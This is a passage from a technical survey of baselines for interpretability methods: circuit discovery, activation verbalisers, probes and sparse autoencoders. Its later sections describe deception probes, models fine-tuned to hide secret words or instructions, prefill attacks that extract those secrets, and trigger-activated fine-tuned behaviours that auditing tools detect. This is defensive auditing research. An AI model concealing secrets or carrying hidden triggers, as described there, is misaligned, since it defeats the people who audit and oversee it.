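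The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. If the trained and untrained models both score 1, the baseline-corrected score is (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), which is undefined, so it cannot show whether training contributed anything.

In practice, the flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. A third algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item and computes the rest in one step, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the first item does seem to be encoded in the activations.

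### Linear maps as a constraint

One reply is to keep φ linear, since the proof then no longer applies. Sutter and colleagues' results support this restriction. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their IIA rose during training along with the model's accuracy on the task. So the usual method can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one here.

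But a linear map tests both whether the network uses the variable and whether it stores the variable linearly. In the trained three-layer network, IIA fell sharply at the last layer with linear maps but stayed near the maximum with non-linear maps. The last layer may store the variable non-linearly, or the non-linear map may be computing it. IIA can't distinguish these possibilities, and there is independent evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never resolved it.

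Linear alignment maps also need a null model. Sutter and colleagues mention earlier studies in which causal abstraction methods scored above chance on random networks. A high IIA is therefore more informative if the researcher also trains the same type of map on an untrained copy of the network and reports both scores. Earlier work has also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to alignment maps.

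### Finding the circuit by the size of its weights

The null baselines so far remove the network's training. A testbed with a planted circuit also allows a structure-only predictor, a baseline that takes little compute. It ranks components or edges by their weights or their place in the architecture, without intervening on the network.

Tracr models look especially vulnerable to this. Tan and colleagues write the connection from component s to a later component t as a single matrix,

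W_edge = W_read(t) · W_write(s),

where W_write(s) puts the output of s into the residual stream and W_read(t) extracts the input of t. The formula is exact for Tracr and InterpBench models, which have no normalisation layers. Tracr gives each program variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. If s writes only to dimensions 1 and 2 and t reads only from 3 and 4, the product is zero and the edge can't carry anything. Sorting the edges by the norm of W_edge, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, should therefore put most of the true circuit at the top without a single causal test.

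This norm sort is this report's proposal, based on an analogy with sorting variables by variance in causal discovery. Tan and colleagues' comparison of circuit methods doesn't include it. The sort would take a few lines of code, and a version that ranks components by the average size of their output would need only ordinary runs of the model.

Rescaling would weaken the cue without removing it. Multiplying an attention head's value weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but alters the norms of its edges, much as a change of units alters a variance. But zeros stay zero under any rescaling, so hiding them requires new weights, as in InterpBench. InterpBench's training penalises components outside the circuit for affecting the network's output, and the easiest way to reduce that penalty may be to make those components' own outputs very small.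 Sorting InterpBench's edges by norm would show how much of the cue remains.

Two published results come close to such a baseline. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, rank attention heads without overwriting any activations. They train a sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs for ten prompts, half of them corrupted so that they have no correct answer, and label each output with its most active latent. Heads rank higher if more of their labels occur only with the intact prompts. On three well-studied tasks, this method recovered the published circuits better than ACDC and two other methods, although it did not beat ACDC on the edges of one task. It usually took under 15 seconds. A head could respond to the difference between intact and corrupted prompts without influencing the answer, so good agreement with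 a known circuit is not in itself causal evidence.

Tan and colleagues adapted PGExplainer to score edges from features of the weights alone, and reached a median AUROC of 0.950 on InterpBench-style cases. Their method fits a new scorer to each case by running the model with edges masked, so it is not a structure-only predictor. The features only have to distinguish the edges from one another, so the result doesn't show that large weights indicate which edges belong to the circuit.

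A component's type can also reveal its role. Khan and colleagues had language-model agents explain InterpBench's 163 circuit components, partly by choosing one of five role labels for each. The most common label, "mapper", applies to 72 of them, so always choosing it gives an accuracy of 0.44. The published counts suggest a better rule. The number of attention components (43) equals the number of components labelled "aggregator" (32) or "router" (11), and the number of MLPs (120) equals the total for the other three labels. If the labels divide this way, answering "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every attention component gives an accuracy of (72 + 32) / 163 = 0.64.

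| Model behind the agent | Label accuracy | Corrected against "mapper" | Corrected against the component-type rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Qwen's lead over the rule is smaller than its standard error, which is 0.04 with 163 components. Khan and colleagues also graded written descriptions of each component's role, which no such rule could produce. Qwen scored 0.25 on these and the other models scored between 0.46 and 0.59, so the descriptions separate the models better than the labels do.

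### A predictor trained on known circuits

Tan and colleagues' main method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains one graph neural network on 25 cases with known circuits and applies it to 16 unseen ones. For each edge, the network receives the activations at its source and the message along the edge, for both clean and corrupted prompts. It also receives the gradient at the edge's target and the same gradient mapped back to the source. These are the ingredients of edge attribution patching (EAP), an existing method that estimates the effect of corrupting an edge as

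gradient · (corrupted message − clean message).

GCL could therefore learn to reproduce EAP, but it also passes information between connected edges. To measure what this adds, Tan and colleagues trained a control with the same features but no connections.

| Method | Median AUROC | Precision at true size | Recall at true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG (EAP with averaged gradients) | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
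| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| GCL without connections | 0.858 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| Random edges (expected) | 0.5 | about 0.06 | about 0.06 |

(Medians over the 16 unseen cases. AUROC uses every score threshold. Precision and recall are for circuits with no more edges than the true one, and come from a different version of GCL. The last row follows from the median circuit's share of edges, 5.7%.)

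Tan and colleagues' preferred AUROC uses only ten fixed circuit sizes. By that measure, GCL scores 0.946 and the control 0.926, and PGExplainer moves slightly ahead of GCL. The advantage of the connections therefore ranges from 0.02 to 0.09, depending on how the curve is drawn. The advantage also depends on the type of graph network, and with one alternative the control scored higher than the connected version (0.918 against 0.903).

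AUROC makes all these methods look better than they are because circuits are sparse. In a graph with 262 edges, 15 of them in the circuit, an AUROC of 0.946 means that about 13 of the 247 other edges (5.4%) rank above the average circuit edge. That is nearly as many as there are circuit edges, which is why GCL's precision is only about a half.

GCL transfers to unseen programs, some with much larger graphs than any in its training set. Many InterpBench cases share the same circuits, so a predictor could have scored well on a random split of the original benchmark by remembering common ones. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues removed 48 of the 84 program-based cases because their circuits matched those of eight cases they kept. They also put cases with similar programs or circuits on the same side of the split.

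The control without connections still uses activations and gradients, so it doesn't measure how much of the transfer comes from an edge's position alone. A simple baseline would score each edge by how often edges between the same component types in the same layers appear in the training circuits. Of the 25 training cases, 21 have graphs of the same size, so these positional patterns would be easy to learn.

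The same baseline would suit *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges while preserving a model's behaviour. The trained policy finds faithful circuits for 12 training behaviours and for unseen ones without a new search. If the behaviours rely on many of the same edges, one fixed circuit might do nearly as well on all of them as the policy's circuits.

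## 2025: predictors that see the input but not the model

A language model's activations depend on both the model and the prompt, so a method that reads them may reveal something about the model or may only recover information already in the prompt. Comparison with a randomised network does not fully separate these cases, because a trained network may make the prompt's content easier to extract without adding anything to it. An input-only predictor, which is given the prompt but not the model, is a more direct test, much as a hypothesis-only classifier tests whether an inference problem needs its premise.

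### Turning activations into sentences

Some methods pass a target model's activations to a language model called the verbaliser and ask it in plain English what they contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested two of these methods. Patchscopes pastes the activation of a single token into the verbaliser while it processes a question or an unfinished sentence. Patchscopes needs no training if the target and the verbaliser are the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations, then pastes in the activations of all tokens from one layer.

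The team used a task from earlier papers on these methods. Each item links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, "currency" links the United States to the dollar. The target model reads an input about the subject, and the verbaliser must name the object within 20 tokens. For the baseline, the team gave the same language model the input text and the question, without activations.

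| Relation | LIT | Patchscopes | Text and question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food to country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete to position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product to company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star to constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

(Accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbaliser, averaged over the target's layers 1 to 15.)

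With another model, Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Li and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the baseline. This is true of the averages, but LIT had a statistically significant lead on athletes' positions with both models. However, the scoring favoured the verbalisers. The baseline tends to give wordy answers that may not reach the answer within 20 tokens, while Patchscopes gets one attempt for each of the verbaliser's 32 layers and is marked correct if any attempt contains the answer.

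The team then showed that LIT's activations contain enough of the prompt to explain its score. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of layer 15, and gave Llama only the reconstruction and the question. The average accuracy was again 0.64.

The baseline in the table has access to more than the input because it is a copy of the target. It computes the same activations from the input and has the same knowledge of currencies and athletes. The tie shows that these questions can be answered without a verbaliser, but not whether the verbaliser used its own knowledge or the target's. A verbaliser from another model family would have different knowledge, but such verbalisers do not work well yet. When Ministral was given Llama's activations through LIT, its accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20 on every relation.

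### Facts that only one model knows

Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the target on facts that the verbaliser could not know. They wrote biographies and interviews for made-up people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In the first version of these texts, the attributes fit the stereotype suggested by the person's name. In the second, the team shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the names and the attributes were fantasy words.

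| Version | Text and question only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(Accuracy averaged over the six attributes, with a verbaliser that had not learned the facts.)

In the first version, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the baseline. With shuffled attributes, its accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The verbalisers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so they were mostly guesses from the name, and LIT's lead over the baseline was not good evidence that it reads the target's knowledge.

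The zeros in the last row could also mean that the activations don't contain the facts in readable form. To check this, the team trained a linear probe on a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe's accuracy averaged 0.25 on people not seen in training, while guessing among ten equally common answers would give 0.10. The activations therefore seem to contain some of the information, but the probe is a weak positive control.

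The most telling comparison uses a verbaliser that has learned the fantasy facts.

| Who learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbaliser | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

(Accuracy averaged over the six attributes.)

The target in the second row serves as a null model. It lacks the facts, so a verbaliser that faithfully reported the information in the target would score about zero. Both methods scored at least as well with this target as with the one that had the facts, which suggests that the answers came from the verbaliser.

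### Word counts against probes

For probes, the usual input-only predictor is a simple text classifier. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of words and word pairs, with rarer ones weighted more heavily. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection, because slurs and stock phrases predict the label. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on such data is therefore little evidence that the model represents toxicity. Sentiment is harder to predict from word counts, because negation can turn a negative word into praise, as in "not bad".

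A text classifier also needs enough training data to be a fair baseline. The TF-IDF classifier's AUROC for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) report that a probe on SAE latents classified the sentiment of film reviews with an accuracy of 0.761, compared with 0.629 for a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. They conclude that the probe does more than detect sentiment words. But word-count classifiers scored around 80% on this dataset's standard test when the dataset came out in 2013, so the baseline may have been weak.

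*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, makes a stronger case for probes. The team tested whether a model's activations show what a user's request requires. Each request has three yes/no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. The team trained linear probes on the model's activations just before it starts answering each of 1,600 requests. They also trained three text classifiers on the same requests. The first used counts of words and word pairs, the second added short letter sequences (n-grams), and the third used sentence vectors from a separate network called E5.

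They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is in the request.

| Test | Probe | Word counts | N-grams | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, all three labels correct | 94.02 | 83.26 | 85.98 | 84.13 |
| Misleading requests, targeted label correct | 79.09 | 61.82 | 62.27 | 62.27 |
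| Misleading requests, all three labels correct | 60.45 | 38.64 | 35.91 | 37.27 |

(Accuracy in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B. The targeted label is the one that the wording misrepresents.)

The probe's lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points on ordinary requests to 17 on the targeted labels. On requests with misleading wording about processing, both count-based classifiers scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The probe must therefore use something other than the surface patterns these classifiers learned. Probes on three other models had similar leads.

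This result suggests that Llama's processing makes these labels easy to recover with a linear probe, but it doesn't mean that the activations contain anything missing from the text. GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests, and the team kept only those that passed a check in which Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them from the text alone, so a stronger model than E5 can evidently work out the labels without access to Llama.

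Deception probes should be compared with a strong language model that reads only the text. *Caught in the Act* (2025) compares linear probes with GPT-4o, which judges each argument from its text alone. If GPT-4o can label an argument as deceptive from its wording or false claims, a probe that agrees with it may be detecting those features of the text rather than an intention to deceive.

### Predictions from input embeddings

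Some researchers have asked language models to predict labels derived from the models' own activations, and interpreted success as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether the labels could be predicted from the input alone. In one such study, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the sentences' input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. These classifiers did as well as the model or better.

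Another study had measured how strongly a model's belief in a fact, such as the capital of France, resisted a prompt that gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. The model then had to predict whether the strength of each belief was in the low, middle or high group. Singh and colleagues' classifier received only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, "France" and "Rome".

| Model and belief | Model's own prediction | Classifier with two names |
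|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true fact | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true fact | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 0.42 | 0.50 |

(Accuracy on three classes.)

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties such as how common a name is. The classifier is not strictly input-only, because its embeddings come from the target model, but it has no access to context or to anything the layers compute.

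Probes that read a city's coordinates or the date of an event from activations need the same baseline. A city's name tends to occur near the names of its country and neighbouring cities, so even a fixed word vector can encode its rough location. Comparing the probe's results on such vectors with its results on activations would show how much the model's layers add.

### A lookup table for tokens

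SAE latents may also do little more than record the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran single tokens through GPT-2 Small and checked which latents of a public SAE each one activated. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to short sequences being far more frequent in the training text than any particular long context, so that an SAE reduces its error most by memorising them.

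They therefore added a lookup table to the SAE:

x̂ = Dz + c + T[t],

where T[t] is a learned vector for the current token t. Each vector starts as the model's activation for that token without any context. Because the table supplies a basic reconstruction of the token, the latents are free to represent what the context adds. In GPT-2 Small, the new SAEs reconstructed activations equally well with about 25% fewer active latents. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning). The average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0, but they warn that the sample is small.

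The table can also serve as a baseline for any SAE's reconstruction score. Researchers would measure how well the table alone reconstructs the activations, then report how much of the remaining error the SAE removes. This baseline lacks context, but it does have access to the model because the table's vectors come from the target's activations.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) places 91% of GPT-2 Small's single-token latents in the first layer, counting only latents that fire on one word and its variants. Dooms and Wilhelm's latents respond to a token presented alone and may also fire on other tokens, so this result does not necessarily contradict the high estimates for GPT-2 Small.

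### What activations add to the text

If a text classifier and a probe have similar scores, they may succeed on the same examples or on different ones. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the activations φ(X) of a text X, and another on B with zeros in place of the activations. The difference in performance is what the activations add:

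Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

They base this on usable information, which depends on what kind of probe a researcher allows. For a family of probes V, such as all linear classifiers, H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average prediction error, measured in bits, that any probe in V can achieve on the label Y from the representation R. The usable information that activations add to the baseline is then

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)).

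This definition avoids the problem Pimentel and colleagues had raised, that activations never contain more information about a label than the sentence itself. They used mutual information, which assumes unlimited computation. Hewitt and colleagues point out that by this measure an encrypted document is as informative about its topic as a readable one. If only a limited family of probes is allowed, processing can increase the information those probes can use.

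In an invented example, a probe has to classify 1,000 customer messages as urgent or not, and half of them are urgent. The text classifier can label 600 messages without guessing and has to guess on the other 400. The activations contain enough information to label 500 messages, of which 300 are among those 600 and 200 are among the 400 that the text classifier has to guess on.

| Predictor | Messages settled | Accuracy | Error, bits per message |
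|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 600 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Activations only | 500 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Text and activations | 800 | 90% | 0.2 |

Conditional probing gives +10 points, or 0.2 bits, and the baseline-corrected score is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5. Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's gives −5 points, which wrongly suggests that the activations are useless. Another set of activations might settle 550 messages, all of them among the 600 that the text classifier settles. A probe on those activations alone would be more accurate than the first probe, at 77.5%, but the activations would add nothing to the text classifier.

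Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline. For parts of speech, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent difference between the layers came from information already in the word vectors. In theory, the conditional value can never be lower than the subtraction value, but for sentiment in the first layer it was 0.17 bits compared with 0.18, so the estimates contain some error.

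How much the activations add also depends on whether the baseline has the model's weights. If it does, it can run the model on the text and compute the activations itself, as the copy of Llama did in the verbalisation study, so the activations may add nothing. The baseline therefore must not have access to the weights.

If B is only a bag of words, however, a positive result may only mean that the activations represent the text better than word counts do. A strong outside language model is a harder baseline to beat. If the label depends only on the text, as toxicity does, a good enough outside model could match any probe. But when the label depends on the probed model, such as a secret it learned in fine-tuning, the same text can have different labels for different models, and the text alone can't determine which one applies.

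### Questioning the model

Researchers can plant such secrets in a model to create a testbed with known answers. An auditor can question the model without looking inside it. A white-box method, which uses weights or activations, has to beat this black-box baseline.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares white-box and black-box methods on models trained to keep secrets. White-box methods usually helped an auditor more than inputs and outputs alone, but they were less successful than the best black-box attacks. White-box methods looked unrealistically good on early versions of some models because fine-tuning had biased the activations towards the secret.

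Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million varied examples and tested them on three types of secret-keeping model. For the first type, they fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The new verbaliser identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Its prior training can't explain this, since that training didn't include the fine-tuned models. An input-only predictor given the list of 20 words would score 5%, so the corrected score is (0.21 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.17.

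The verbaliser matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three types of secret. That method just gives the model the beginning of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and lets the model finish it.

For another type of secret, the verbaliser scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. The models with this secret follow a hidden instruction written in the prompt in base64, a standard text encoding. Anyone can decode base64, although Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. An input-only predictor with a decoder might do very well, so this test is weak evidence that the verbaliser reads anything beyond the input.

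Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, report a much larger advantage over questioning. They fine-tuned thousands of models, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message contains a trigger. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), trains a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its fine-tuning changed it. They trained the add-on on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 others. For the baselines, they either asked each model what topic it was trained on or asked it 20 ordinary questions, and another language model guessed the topic from the answers.

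| Trigger | One direct question | 20 questions | DIT | DIT corrected against 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code at the start of the message | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 | 0.93 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 | 0.90 |
| Invisible character anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 | 0.84 |

(Similarity of the guess to the true topic on a five-point scale. The corrected score uses 5 as the ceiling.)

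Most of the gap comes from the trigger. When Goel and colleagues added the code to each of the 20 questions, questioning did about as well as DIT. The code begins with three secret digits, so an auditor who knew the format could try all 1,000 combinations. DIT was trained on thousands of models with this kind of trigger, while the baseline auditor had no such experience. The invisible characters make the comparison fairer because DIT was not trained on them either, and DIT still scored far higher than questioning.

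## 2026: random dictionaries against trained sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on untrained networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network and removed part of what the SAE learns. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random feature directions, using two language models. If a high score shows that an SAE has found the network's own features, the SAEs with random directions should score much lower. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew.

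### Planted features

The artificial activations have 100 dimensions and contain 3,200 features, each with a random direction fᵢ of length 1. An activation vector is

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a strength close to 1. About 20 features are active at a time. In one version of the data, all features are equally common. In the other, the most common are active in 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million, because frequencies in real networks also vary widely. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

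Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 if the prediction is always the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. To measure recovery, they computed the cosine between each feature and its closest latent direction, and counted values above 0.8 as matches.

| Architecture | Distinctive rule | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
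|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the k largest latents in every sample | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | keeps k latents per sample on average over a batch | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | learns a firing threshold for each latent | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | must also reconstruct from its first latents alone | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful architectures still explained about 67% of the variance. With uneven frequencies, all four explained about 71%.

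A random dictionary would recover no features at this threshold. The cosine between two random directions in 100 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, and the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.35 with a given feature. If researchers reported the average best cosine instead of a count of matches, the same dictionary would score about 0.35 rather than 0.

The 7–9% figure counts every feature equally, although some are active thousands of times as often as others. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. Given the range of frequencies, the most common fraction q of the features accounts for

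1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all activity. The top 8% therefore account for about 55%, and TopK's 43% for almost 99% if they too are the most common. A researcher looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour should worry about the missing 92%. For someone who wants to describe most of what happens in a network, the result is less bad than it sounds.

Frequency can't explain the result on the other version of the data, where an SAE reached 67% with almost no features recovered. An SAE can reconstruct data well with the wrong directions. Suppose two features are at right angles, with strengths x₁ and x₂. One latent computes 5x₁ + 4x₂ and the other 4x₁ + 5x₂. The decoder can solve these two equations and rebuild both features exactly. Its directions are then proportional to (5, −4) and (−4, 5), and each has a cosine of only 0.78 with the nearest feature. However, both latents fire when just one feature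 is active, and limits on the number of active latents are supposed to rule out such solutions.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limits don't always lead to the true features. Even when features are so rare that two hardly ever occur together, some solutions with essentially no reconstruction error match none of the true features. Training can also get stuck before the error gets that low. In the paper's smallest example, one latent responds to both of two features and outputs the average of their directions, while the second latent never fires. No small change to the weights brings an improvement, so the second latent stays dead.

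The data of Korznikov and colleagues are also harder to reconstruct than their simple formula suggests. An encoder that knows all the true directions and measures how far x points along each would get a reading of about 1 for an active feature, but overlap with the other active features would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.46. About 50 of the 3,180 inactive features would then also read above 1. The encoder couldn't reliably pick out the 20 active features, so even an SAE with the correct dictionary would reconstruct imperfectly. Running this encoder would show how much of the missing 29% to 33% is avoidable.

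TopK's 99.9% is a positive control because it shows that the directions can be learned from the equal-frequency data. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves training less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK should suit these data at least as well, because the number of active features varies between samples (by about 4.5 either way) and BatchTopK can adapt to that. Its near-total failure may therefore be due more to how training went than to what the architecture can represent.

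### A larger testbed

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to fire together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The directions overlap less than in the smaller dataset. A feature's largest absolute cosine with any other averages 0.15, compared with about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much. They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they believe real SAEs always have fewer latents than the network has features.

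Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and compute its F1. The best SAE architecture averaged about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the correct labels on the same activations, reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs missed information that a linear method could recover. A common defence of SAEs on real networks is that some features aren't linear directions, but that can't explain the shortfall here because the features were linear by design.

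Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on this benchmark.

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Mean best cosine, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Mean best cosine, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

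(k is the number of active latents.)

A random dictionary with a few thousand latents would have a mean best cosine of about 0.13 in 768 dimensions, so every SAE learned something about the features. Matryoshka comes last here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it recovered features best of the five architectures they tested, which included BatchTopK and JumpReLU. In their tests, it did much worse when few latents were active, apparently because many of its latents had died. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different similarity measures. Because Matryoshka's ranking reversed on the same benchmark, a low recovery score is weak evidence against an architecture unless the researchers have tuned its training.

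Matching Pursuit SAEs are the clearest case of good reconstruction without good features. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents from the input in one step, whereas a Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction fits the input best, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which made the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other architectures explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more even as they matched the true features less well.

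A calculation with random directions suggests why. The best of 4,096 random directions accounts for about 0.8% of an arbitrary vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, and about 5% in 256. A search that chooses again at every step benefits from these chance fits each time, whether or not the chosen latents correspond to features. Matching Pursuit's recovery falls even though chance similarity to the true features rises, from a cosine of about 0.10 to 0.25 for the best match.

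### Three partly frozen SAEs

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. They trained all of them on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens and 32 latents per activation dimension.

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. Training adjusts the encoder, which decides when each latent fires.
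- The frozen encoder has random weights for detecting when a latent should fire. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the feature directions.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and may change them, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

Only the first of these has a strictly random dictionary, and even its best version uses some information about the real activations. Korznikov and colleagues draw the dictionary's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as those activations, so directions along which the activations vary strongly are more likely to be drawn. When the directions are drawn uniformly instead, the frozen decoder's explained variance falls from 0.570 to 0.430.

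Besides reconstruction, the comparison used three common tests of SAEs. In sparse probing, researchers find the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and train a linear probe on the top one or the top five. RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit one fact without changing others. For example, they transfer some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. A trained mask selects the latents to transfer. The third test is an auto-interpretability score.

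| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

(BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents, averages over three random seeds.)

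The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieves all three scores. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which is far behind on editing. For interpretability, the paper reports a score of 0.88 for the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

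"Match" is also too strong for many individual comparisons. Across both models, two layers of Gemma and all the frozen variants, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per version, some of the differences that were not significant may also be real.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

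A cosine of 0.8 sounds like a direction that has barely moved, but it leaves plenty of room for learning. Let w₀ be the random starting direction and u any target at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

w = 0.8 w₀ + 0.6 u

has length 1, satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the target. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Nearly every starting direction is therefore almost at right angles to any given target, and training can raise its cosine to about 30 times the chance level. The best placed of the 73,728 latents can get slightly further, to about 0.67.

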